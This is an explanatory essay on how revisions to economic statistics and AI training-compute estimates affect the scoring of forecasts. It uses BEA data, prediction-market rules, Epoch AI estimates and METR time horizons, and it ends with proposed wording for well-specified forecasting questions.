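Business investment in the early 1980s is an example of how much revisions can change a past growth rate. Croushore and Stark list figures from four data vintages for the average annual growth of real business fixed investment (spending on buildings and equipment, adjusted for inflation) from the end of 1979 to the end of 1984. Suppose that in 1979 one forecaster had predicted growth of 2.5% a year and another 4.0%.

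| Vintage | Recorded growth | Error of the 2.5% forecast | Error of the 4.0% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1985 | 4.6% | −2.1 | −0.6 |
| November 1991 | 2.4% | +0.1 | +1.6 |
| November 1995 | 2.4% | +0.1 | +1.6 |
| August 1999 | 3.5% | −1.0 | +0.5 |

The 4.0% forecast was better when scored against the 1985 and 1999 figures, but much worse against those of 1991 and 1995. Over the whole five years, investment grew 25% according to the 1985 figures, 13% according to those of 1991 and 1995, and 19% according to those of 1999.

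The BEA had changed how it calculated growth for those years. Until 1996, it valued every year's purchases at the prices of a single base year. This gives too much weight to goods that have become cheaper since that year, such as computers. Because companies tend to buy more of whatever gets cheaper, measured growth is too fast after the base year and too slow before it. In December 1985 the BEA moved the base year from 1972 to 1982, which would explain much of the fall from 4.6% to 2.4%. In 1996 it switched to chain weighting, which keeps updating the prices, and the estimate rose to 3.5%. Estimated investment growth for 1989–1994 fell from 5.7% to 2.7%, largely because of the same switch.

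Estimates of growth in total output from 1979 to 1984 stayed between 1.9% and 2.2% across the same four vintages. Forecasts of a broad total are therefore easier to score than forecasts of one volatile part.

### News and noise

The right way to score a forecast depends partly on why the first figure was wrong. *News or Noise* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) distinguishes two extreme cases.

A revision is "news" if the first figure was an efficient forecast of the final one, which means it made the best use of everything known at the time. Nobody could then have predicted the revision, because it comes from later data. A revision is "noise" if the first figure was the final one plus a measurement error, for instance from a small sample or a clerical mistake.

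If F is the first figure and L the final one, economists can test for news by fitting

L − F = a + b × F

If the revision is news, a and b should both be zero apart from chance, because the first figure was already known and can't help to predict the revision. To test for noise, they put the final figure on the right instead:

L − F = a + b × L

If the revision is noise, b should be zero in this regression, because measurement error is unrelated to the true value. In the first regression, b would then be negative, because an unusually high first figure probably contains a positive error that the revision will remove.

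Mankiw and Shapiro applied these ideas to US GNP growth from 1976 to 1982, using series with constant definitions so that only new data could cause revisions. They regressed the revision to real growth, from the estimate 15 days after the quarter to the final figure, on the 15-day estimate. Neither the intercept (a = 0.40) nor the slope (b = −0.01) was statistically significant. Interest rates and stock returns didn't predict the revisions either. They tested for noise with correlations, which are equivalent to the slope test, and found that revisions were often correlated with the later figures. They concluded that the revisions were mostly news, though less decisively for real growth than for growth in current dollars.

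The spread of the growth rates can be used to check whether revisions add news or remove noise. The 15-day estimates of real growth had a standard deviation of 4.0 points, and the revisions to them had a standard deviation of 2.2. If the revisions added news, the final figures should vary more than the first ones, with a standard deviation of √(4.0² + 2.2²), or 4.6. If the revisions removed noise, the final figures should vary less, with a standard deviation of √(4.0² − 2.2²), or 3.3. The final figures had a standard deviation of 4.6, which is consistent with news.

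Mankiw and Shapiro acknowledged that their small sample of 28 quarters weakens some of their tests. They also found an exception in the small revision between 45 and 75 days after the quarter, which tended to be upward and so was partly predictable.

In earlier work with David Runkle, however, Mankiw and Shapiro had found that revisions to US money supply figures were closer to noise. They suggested that the difference arises because BEA staff use judgment to adjust their GNP estimates before publication, whereas the Federal Reserve may be reluctant to adjust its figures this way because it also controls the money supply.

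When data are noisy, the best estimate of the final figure lies between the first figure and the long-run average. Suppose true growth averages 2% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The share of the first figure's deviation from the average that is likely to be real is 4² / (4² + 3²), or 64%. A first figure of 7% then suggests true growth of about 5.2%, so a forecaster who predicted 5% deserves a better score than they would get against the first figure.

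### Splitting the error

Adding and subtracting the first release splits any forecast error into two parts:

forecast − final = (forecast − first release) + (first release − final)

The forecaster is responsible only for the first part of the error, unless the revision was predictable. If we treat the November 1985 figure for business investment as the first release and the August 1999 figure as the final one, the 4.0% forecast has an error of −0.6 + 1.1 = +0.5, and the 2.5% forecast has an error of −2.1 + 1.1 = −1.0. The revision adds 1.1 points to both errors, which makes the 2.5% forecast's error smaller and changes the 4.0% forecast from too low to too high.

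Economists score a set of forecasts by the average squared error. The error against the final figure is the error against the first release plus the revision, so its square is the sum of the squared error against the first release, the squared revision, and twice the product of that error and the revision. If revisions are news with an average of zero, the product averages zero, because nobody could have known the revision when making the forecast. The average squared error against the final figure then equals the one against the first release plus the average squared revision. If revisions are noise, the average squared error is instead larger against the first release, by the average squared measurement error.

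In both cases every forecaster's average squared error changes by the same amount, so over many forecasts the ranking should stay the same. But predictable revisions can change the ranking. If an agency's first figures are usually half a point too low, a forecaster who aims at the first release will beat one who aims at the final figure when both are scored against the first release, but will lose when they are scored against the final figure.

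The Philadelphia Fed has tested how much this matters. Each quarter, its Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists to forecast that quarter and the next four. *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Stark, 2010) scored the survey's forecasts for 1985 to 2007 against five versions of the outcome. The table shows root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

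| Version of the outcome | GDP growth, current quarter | GDP growth, four quarters ahead | Inflation, current quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 1.40 | 1.78 | 0.86 |
| One quarter later | 1.68 | 1.95 | 0.86 |
| Five quarters later | 1.84 | 2.08 | 0.86 |
| Nine quarters later | 1.87 | 2.18 | 0.84 |
| Latest, as of 2010 | 1.92 | 2.18 | 0.83 |

For GDP growth, the errors rise or stay level with each revision, as expected if revisions are news. The sizes of the increases are also consistent with this, because forecasts for the current quarter and for four quarters ahead both imply a typical revision of about 1.3 points. For the current quarter, the average squared error rises by 1.92² − 1.40² = 1.73, whose square root is about 1.3. When forecasts for the current quarter are scored against the latest data, revisions account for almost half of the squared error.

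Forecast errors for inflation, by contrast, barely change as the data improve, and errors for consumer spending generally fall, which is more like what happens when revisions remove noise. Even for output, the errors Croushore and Stark measured were lower with the 1999 vintage than with earlier figures, perhaps because that vintage included the changes of definition.

The survey's lead over simple statistical methods mostly survived the revisions. For current-quarter growth, Stark found that the survey's error was 19% smaller than that of a method using only past growth rates when both were scored against the first release, and 9% smaller against the latest data. Adding the same squared revision to both squared errors would alone have reduced the lead to about 12%. The evidence for a real difference also weakened. A gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 2% of the time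 with the first release and about 17% with the latest data, so someone who saw only the latest data could reasonably doubt that the economists had any advantage.

### Scoring against the first release

Prediction markets usually settle on the first release, because traders want to be paid soon and the answer can't change afterwards. Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, lists contracts on whether quarterly GDP growth will exceed a given percentage. Kalshi's *Rule 40.2 New Contract Submission* (2021), a filing with the US regulator, names the BEA's advance estimate, its first for the quarter, as the deciding figure. The contract rules in Kalshi's *GDP* use the value at expiration, which is normally also the advance estimate because its release triggers the expiration. Later revisions don't count. The annual contract in Kalshi's *GDPYEAR* also uses the advance estimate.

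This rule locks in the first figure's errors. If the advance estimate is 2.0%, a contract on growth above 2.0% pays nothing, even if the BEA publishes 2.1% a month later. The rule suits traders who want to bet on the announcement, but it's less suitable for judging who understood the economy best.

It also needs a fallback in case the first release never appears. Under the 2021 filing, a Kalshi contract without data would resolve to "No". The rules in *GDP* instead use the most recent estimate for the previous quarter, so growth in the wrong quarter could decide the outcome. Polymarket, another prediction market, has a better fallback in the rules reproduced in Polymarket Explorer's *US GDP growth in Q2 2026*. Those rules use the BEA's second or third estimate first, and an earlier quarter's figure only if no estimate appears before the next quarter's is due.

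Small differences in wording can decide whether a contract that covers several quarters pays. One version of Kalshi's recession contract, *NBERRECSS*, pays if growth is negative in two consecutive quarters by the "most recent estimates". Suppose the BEA first reports −0.1% for the first quarter, revises it to +0.2%, and then reports −0.5% for the second. Only one quarter is negative by the most recent estimates, so this version would not pay. A newer listing uses the advance estimate for each quarter, so it would pay because both were negative.

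A forecasting question that names an agency as its source, but not which release counts, is open to dispute. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes a market on whether a very large earthquake would happen before August. Soon after the US Geological Survey reported a qualifying earthquake, a user proposed settling the market. But the agency routinely revises its earthquake data, sometimes within hours, and traders can cite those revisions to dispute a settlement.

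### Scoring after a fixed delay

Scoring every forecast a fixed time after the first release, such as five quarters, gives the agency time to make its routine corrections and treats all forecasts alike. In Stark's results for current-quarter growth, half of the total increase in squared error appeared within one quarter and more than four fifths within five, so waiting longer would add little.

Apart from the wait, the disadvantage is that an overhaul may fall within the delay for some forecasts and not for others. Croushore and Stark therefore mention the option of using the last vintage before the next overhaul. Forecasters then don't have to predict changes in the BEA's methods. But the delay varies, because a quarter that ends just before an overhaul gets only its earliest estimates, while one that ends just after may get almost five years of corrections.

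The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* gives the forecasts alongside all five versions of the outcome and leaves users to choose which one to score against. Stark based his uncertainty ranges for new forecasts on past errors measured against the figures from five quarters after the first release.

Publishing several scores is the most informative approach for research. A contract or a tournament with prizes needs a single score, and forecasters who can choose the version of the data afterwards will be tempted to pick the one that gives them the best score.

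### Scoring against the latest value

The latest figures usually incorporate the most data, so they are a natural choice for someone who wants to know what really happened. But scores based on them are never final, as the two investment forecasts show, and they reflect later changes in definitions as well as forecast errors.

This rule also makes it hard to compare forecasts from different years, because the BEA has revised the figures for old quarters many times and those for last quarter hardly at all. If typical errors were still the same as in Stark's study, economists' forecasts of the quarter they were in would have an error of 1.92 points for old quarters and 1.40 for the newest one. Their errors would seem to have fallen by 27% even though their forecasts had not improved.

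### Scoring against a range

If nobody knows the true value yet, a scorer can use a probability distribution for it instead of a single number. For example, Mankiw and Shapiro's results imply that if the 15-day estimate of real GNP growth is zero, the final figure has an 80% chance of being between −2.8% and +2.8%, and an 18% chance of being above 2%.

For a forecast of the growth rate itself, this changes little. If the distribution has mean m and standard deviation s, the expected squared error of a forecast f is

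(f − m)² + s²

The second term is the same for everyone, so the ranking depends only on the distance from the mean.

The effect is larger for yes-or-no questions. These are often scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1, no counts as 0, and lower scores are better. Suppose the question was whether growth would exceed 2%, and the 15-day estimate is zero. A scorer who uses that estimate counts the answer as no, while one who uses the range averages the Brier scores for yes and no, giving yes a weight of 18%.

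| Forecast probability of yes | Score against the 15-day estimate | Average score over the range |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.173 |
| 18% | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| 30% | 0.090 | 0.162 |

The 2% forecast scores almost perfectly against the 15-day estimate, far better than the 30% forecast. But it scores worst of the three over the range, because it was much too confident about something that is still uncertain.

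This rule has a weakness: someone has to supply the distribution, and forecasters who lose will dispute it. Mankiw and Shapiro's version assumes that future revisions will resemble past ones and follow a bell curve. It also leaves out changes of definition, which would have been the main problem for anyone forecasting business investment. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for its compute estimates have the same limitation.

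## Scoring AI compute forecasts against a tracker that changes

The BEA publishes a figure for every quarter, so economists only have to choose which version to use. Questions about AI training compute are harder to settle because the deciding figure is usually an outsider's estimate, which may never be published or may later change by a factor of three. Forecasting platforms have asked such questions since at least 2021, and their rules for handling missing or revised estimates differ widely.

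### The 2022 tournament and its spending question

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). For one question, they forecast the cost of the compute for the largest AI experiment in 2024, 2030 and 2050. For 2024, Hadshar gives median forecasts of $35 million from the superforecasters and $60 million from the experts.

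Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compared the lower forecast with Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive training run up to 2023 and found the forecast already too low, with more than a year to go. How far too low it was depends on what counts as spending. Cottier and colleagues later estimated $40 million for GPT-4's final training run, barely above the forecast, but $90 million for the whole project's hardware.

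The resolution criteria also included unreleased models, which could change the answer a lot, but the forecasters didn't mention them in their written reasons. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 90 to 165 days, so OpenAI had probably done much of it by the end of 2024. Someone settling the question in January 2025 couldn't have known about that run, but could have included it a year later.

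Some forecasters worked from old figures. One team pointed to GPT-3, which had cost far less than OpenAI's trend implied. Another thought costs had stayed at around $10 million for years. On a separate question about the lowest price of computing power, Hadshar found that some forecasters had used outdated prices and so unknowingly predicted that computing would become more expensive.

A third question asked how much less compute it would take to train an image classifier to AlexNet's level. The reference was an OpenAI table that showed a 44-fold improvement as of May 2019. Extending that trend gave 382-fold by 2024. But one team pointed out that the table was rarely updated, and another noted that nobody seemed to have submitted new results to it. Forecasters therefore had to predict whether anyone would maintain the table as well as how much the algorithms would improve.

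The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known outcomes. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. Forecasters also underestimated AI progress. For three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

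The post gives no result for the spending question. Comparing those forecasts with a trend would also require choosing which systems to base the trend on. In Epoch AI's 2023 study, costs had grown much faster for systems of all sizes than for large-scale ones, so that choice could have made the "simple rule" much harder or easier to beat.

### RAND's question about 10²⁷ FLOP

In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a US or non-US entity would train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027. To resolve the question, the organizers use the developer's statements first, then Epoch AI's estimates. If Epoch AI stops publishing estimates, the organizers consult experts or other research organizations. A "speculative" estimate counts as much as a "confident" one.

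The rules cover late information better than most. If a developer publishes no compute figure, the organizers wait for Epoch AI's estimate. If that estimate is high enough, they settle the question as of the model's publication date and don't score forecasts made after that date. This stops people from earning points for predicting something that has already happened. But the rules set no limit on the wait, and they don't cover the case where Epoch AI lowers its estimate after the organizers have settled the question.

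The organizers void the question if a model published before it opened turns out to have used 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4 is the obvious candidate, since its true compute would only need to be twice the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If errors in the logarithm follow a bell curve and the estimate is good to within a factor of 3 (with 90% confidence), there is a 15% chance that the true value is that high. If it's good to within a factor of 10, the chance is 31%. The rule is fair to forecasters who believed the published figure, but it also discards the outcome in which compute had grown faster than anyone realized.

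The growth rate matters little here, because frontier compute has to grow only 1.4x/year from Grok 4's level to reach 10²⁷ by the deadline. That is far below any rate Epoch AI has found for the frontier. The main uncertainties are whether the estimate of Grok 4's compute is right and whether anyone will publish a figure for a larger model.

In December 2025, the crowd in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave 81% for a US entity and 55% for a non-US one. The 55% seems too high if "non-US" mainly means Chinese. On Epoch AI's trend, Chinese developers would not even match the leading models of January 2025, which used around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, until about the start of 2027.

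Perhaps some forecasters were counting Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Under the question's instructions, users find US models in Epoch AI's database by selecting entries whose country is exactly the United States, and non-US models by selecting entries that don't include the United States. Neither search would find Google DeepMind's models if Epoch AI credits them to both the United States and the United Kingdom, as its national totals suggest.

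The RAND Forecasting Initiative had a plan in case Epoch AI stopped its work, but the initiative ended first, and its website is now a read-only archive. The question may therefore never get an official answer.

### Questions on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus has several similar questions. One of them, *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used* (2021), asks how much compute the largest AI experiment will have used by various dates. The median community forecast for one of those dates was 16,980 petaflop/s-days, and half of the forecasts were between 7,718 and 37,330.

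It's hard to tell how good those forecasts were, because two copies of the Metaculus page show the same forecasts and scores but different final results, 321,000 and 13,500. The median forecast was 19 times too low by the first result and 1.3 times too high by the second. Since the scores are identical, the copies probably show results for two different dates rather than a correction, but neither result has a date beside it.

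The larger result is about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches neither Epoch AI's 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 nor its 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra. Whoever settled the question may have used a different source or an older estimate, but nobody can check without a saved copy of the source they used.

A Metaculus question from the following year, *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used* (2022), asks about the highest *estimated* compute. This small change in wording helps because forecasters predict the published estimate instead of the secret true value. But the question is scheduled to stay open until 2123, and somebody would have to keep publishing estimates until then.

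For cost, Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* has one result so far, $178 million, against a community median of $127.7 million. The forecast was good, because the median was less than a third below the result and the result fell inside the middle half of the predictions. It would look poor if the question had used Cottier and colleagues' preferred method, which gives costs about half as high as cloud rental prices do. The forecasting range also stops at $1 billion, and the median for the latest year listed has reached that limit, so the question for that year is in effect whether a run will cost more than $1 billion.

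An official source can disappear too. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that a model had used at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The community gave this a 90% chance. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, probably because Donald Trump that day revoked the executive order that required developers to report training runs of that size. A month later, xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates used well over 10²⁶ FLOP, so the forecasters seem to have been right about compute but got no credit for it.

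### First estimate or latest method

Two markets on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet with play money, take opposite approaches to revisions. *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* uses OpenAI's own figure or, failing that, the first credible estimate in a linked database, and later changes to the estimate wouldn't count. The other market is about how much compute will go into the first system that meets Anthropic's ASL-3 safety level. If people disagree about how to estimate it, the market's creator will follow the method in Epoch AI's most recent report at the time.

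For GPT-5, using the first estimate would be risky, because early compute estimates for OpenAI's models can be far off. But using the latest method exposes traders to changes in what Epoch AI counts. If it decided to include the compute used to generate training data, for instance, the answer could rise while the market was open.

Before GPT-5 came out, prediction market traders gave a 60% chance that training it would take more than 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One trader had extrapolated from Grok 3 to about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI later judged that GPT-5 had very likely taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which it now estimates at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that's right, the traders favored the wrong outcome, but Epoch AI gave no figure for GPT-5 that could settle the market.

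### Thirty models above 10²⁶ FLOP

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 10 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. A conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, gave about 10 models by 2027, and an aggressive one gave about 80. Epoch AI projected the size of the largest training run each year, the number of notable models, and the distribution of compute among models below the largest.

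The projection includes only models with a new training run. Epoch AI describes the models covered as ones that would enter its notable list after release, but elsewhere in the same report it says it bases the counts on notable models whose compute it can estimate. These descriptions lead to different scores if developers keep their compute secret. Suppose developers release 30 qualifying models by the start of 2027 and Epoch AI can estimate the compute of only 12. A projection of 30 would be exactly right by the first description and 2.5 times too high by the second.

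Epoch AI expected missing estimates to matter less than the choice of scenario. In its data for 2023, 44 of 70 notable base models had a compute estimate. The number with estimates had been growing by 18% a year, and the total by 12%. If both rates continued until 2030, 140 of 155 models would have estimates. This extrapolation already looks doubtful for the largest models, since Costa found no public compute figure for any closed model released in 2026.

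In Epoch AI's mid-2025 survey of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, requiring a compute figure would have reduced the count from 33 models to 25. To find candidates, Epoch AI looked for models that scored at least as well on benchmarks as the weakest ones known to be above the threshold. The search could therefore have missed a model that used a lot of compute but performed badly, and such a model might be discovered later.

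Late additions also affect the count of models. The number of notable models with known compute had fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI thought this was mostly because it hadn't yet found or qualified all the recent ones. Its evidence was that in a copy of the database from a year earlier, the decline began in an earlier year, as you'd expect from a reporting delay.

Epoch AI tested its method by fitting it to data up to 2022 and predicting the number of new models in 2024 above four thresholds. The predictions were off by 5 models on average, and by 8.5 when the method was fitted to data up to 2019. Epoch AI seems to have cut off the 2025 list at those dates instead of using the lists that existed then, so the test has the weakness that economists found in tests on revised data. The 2024 count was also provisional, for the same reason as the recent decline.

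*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the other detailed projection of this kind, uses the same list of notable models, with over 450 compute estimates. If both projections match Epoch AI's count, that would be weaker confirmation than if they had used separate data.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

An example with known models shows how much a single uncertain estimate can tell us about who forecast best. Suppose four people had started from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020 and each applied a different growth rate g to predict GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 2.79 years later, so each forecast is

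3 × 10²³ × g^2.79

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Growth rate | Forecast for GPT-4 (FLOP) | Error against the estimate | Chance of being closest to the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3x/year | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6.5x too low | 25% |
| 3.2x/year | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6x too low | 27% |
| 6.9x/year | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3x too high | 30% |
| 11.5x/year | 3 × 10²⁶ | 14x too high | 18% |

Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, which means the 90% interval extends a factor of 31 either way. All four forecasts fall inside that interval, although 3.2x/year scores best against the point estimate and 11.5x/year scores far worse.

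To compare the slowest forecast with the fastest, assume that the error in the base-10 logarithm follows a bell curve centred on the estimate. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, so the standard deviation is

log₁₀(31) / 1.645 = 1.49 / 1.645 = 0.91 OOM

The slowest forecast is closer to the truth whenever GPT-4's compute was below the point halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. Before rounding, the forecasts are 3.06 × 10²⁴ and 2.73 × 10²⁶, and the halfway point is

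√(3.06 × 10²⁴ × 2.73 × 10²⁶) = 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is log₁₀(2.9 / 2) = 0.16 OOM above the estimate, or 0.16 / 0.91 = 0.18 standard deviations. A bell curve has 57% of its area below that point, so the probability that the slowest forecast is more accurate than the fastest is only about 57%, even though its measured error is less than half as large. The last column of the table uses the same calculation with the halfway points between neighbouring forecasts.

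The result is close to even partly because the estimate happens to be near the midpoint of the two forecasts. A more precise estimate would still help a lot. If GPT-4's figure were accurate to within a factor of 3, the slowest forecast would have a 71% chance of beating the fastest, and neither would have more than a 2% chance of being the closest of the four. Epoch AI's true uncertainty about GPT-4 is probably somewhere between these two cases.

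Only one of the four rates, OpenAI's 11.5x/year, was public in 2020, and it did worst. The 3.2x and 6.9x rates use only models released before GPT-3, but Epoch AI took them from a list it compiled in 2024, with additions and corrected estimates that no forecaster had in 2020. The 2.3x rate comes from the 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues and includes models released after GPT-3. Ranking these three above OpenAI's rate would give them credit for using later information.

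### Why thresholds are fragile

Revising an estimate changes how far off a numerical forecast is, but it can reverse the answer to a yes/no question. Suppose one person had given a 90% chance that GPT-4.5 took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and another had predicted 1.5 × 10²⁶. In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵, so the yes/no question would have resolved no, and the numerical forecast would have been about 2.3 times the estimate. Epoch's current estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁶, so the question would now resolve yes, and the numerical forecast would be about 29% too low.

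| Estimate used | Brier score of the 90% forecast | Error of the size forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.81 | 0.37 OOM too high |
| 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.01 | 0.15 OOM too low |

The revision turns the first forecast from a terrible one into an excellent one. The second was decent before and is somewhat better now.

Even a small revision can change the winning answer if it crosses a boundary. Epoch AI lowered its estimate for Grok 3 from 4.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only 0.12 OOM. One of the boundaries in Manifold's GPT-5 market is 4.5 × 10²⁶, so the same revision to GPT-5 would have changed the winning answer. If an estimate is exactly on a boundary, the market's rule is that the higher range wins, but that will almost never happen, and estimates close to a boundary are much more common.

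Errors also push some yes/no answers in one direction. RAND's question needs only one model above the threshold, and the more models there are just below it, the more likely Epoch AI is to overestimate one enough to cross it. Suppose ten models each took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the estimates are accurate to within a factor of 3, with independent errors. Each estimate has a 15% chance of reaching 10²⁷, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. The question would probably resolve "Yes" even though every model used only half the threshold. Shared errors would make this less likely, but ignoring Epoch AI's confidence ratings makes it more likely.

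Counts of models above a high threshold have a similar bias, because there are usually more models just below the threshold than just above it. If there are 20 models at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 5 at 2 × 10²⁶, and estimates are good to within a factor of 10, about 6 of the smaller models will appear to be above 10²⁶ and between 1 and 2 of the larger ones below it. The expected count is then nearly 10, although the true count is 5. For Epoch AI's projection of 30 models, this overcount would partly offset the omission of models that have no estimate, but the two errors would cancel only by luck.

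A threshold works well for scoring forecasts when no model's estimated training compute is close to it. The estimate for Grok 4 is 50 times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so no plausible revision would put it below the threshold. But forecasters rarely find such questions interesting, since the answer is already known.

### METR's numbered versions

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, publishes a series that is easier to use for forecasting. It measures what models can do, rather than the inputs used to train them, by estimating each model's 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR runs the tests itself, so it doesn't need developers to disclose how they trained the model.

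METR also labels its versions. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it gave horizons of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Sonnet. In March 2026, METR published a correction in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, lowering the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Such a correction can affect a growth rate. The January figures for those two models alone give a horizon doubling time of 3.7 months. If the correction lowered the newer model's figure by the full 20% and left the older one's unchanged, the doubling time would be 4.3 months. But anyone scoring a forecast can see when the correction came and separate its effect from progress in AI. A question should give the date as well as the version number, because the correction changed Time Horizon 1.1 values that METR had already published.

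In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The series therefore gives only a lower limit on the horizons of the most capable models, much as the largest training runs may have no compute estimate. METR could fix this by adding longer tasks, but the new version would then measure something slightly different.

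### What to fix in advance

A question about training compute should specify whether the total includes post-training, generating training data and training a base model. The simplest approach is to copy the source's definition as of the date the question opens. A question about cost should specify whether it covers the final run or the whole project, and whether chip costs are measured by rental price or by the value the chips lose. A question about "frontier" models should specify how many top-ranked models count, since Epoch AI has cut the number from ten to five.

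Asking for a number instead of a yes or no removes most of a question's sensitivity to data revisions, as long as the allowed range is wide enough, and asking for growth is often better still. Someone in mid-2025 who expected the next record model to use three times Grok 3's training compute would have predicted 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. After Grok 3's estimate was revised, a model with exactly three times its compute would use only 1.05 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the forecast would look about 30% too high. If the question had asked for the ratio, with both values taken from the same copy of the data, the forecast would have been exactly right.

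The organizers should save the database when the question opens and again when they settle it, and publish both copies. They can't rely on Epoch AI to do this, since its changelog leaves out revisions to individual estimates. With two copies, anyone can work out how much of a forecaster's error came from revisions, and the organizers can answer complaints about a result like Metaculus' 321,000.

The first estimate of a model's training compute comes too early to score forecasts against when the developer discloses little. GPT-4.5's estimate, for instance, was still far below its current value several months after the release. For a question about the largest run, waiting a year is a reasonable compromise, although there is too little history of revisions to say how many it would catch. RAND's rule of not scoring forecasts made after the model's publication date should apply during the wait.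 After the deadline, the result should stand even if the estimate later changes.

When some models have no published compute estimate, the simplest rule is to ask only about those that do and to say so in the question's title. Forecasters then know that they are predicting disclosure as well as compute. If the organizers want to know about compute itself, they can annul the question when too few developers have a published estimate. The forecast is then conditional on disclosure, and the organizers can ask a second question about how likely disclosure is. They can also reasonably leave the decision to a panel of experts, provided the panel gives a range and the organizers decide beforehand how to score forecasts against it.

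A complete question for 2027 might read: "By what factor will the highest training compute among models published in 2027 exceed the highest among models published before 2027? Both values come from the copy of Epoch AI's database saved on 31 December 2028, under the definition of training compute in force when this question opened. Estimates count whatever their confidence level, and revisions made after that copy was saved are ignored. The question is annulled if fewer than three of five named developers have an estimate for a model published in 2027." The organizers would also need to name someone to settle the question in case they are no longer active at the end of 2028.
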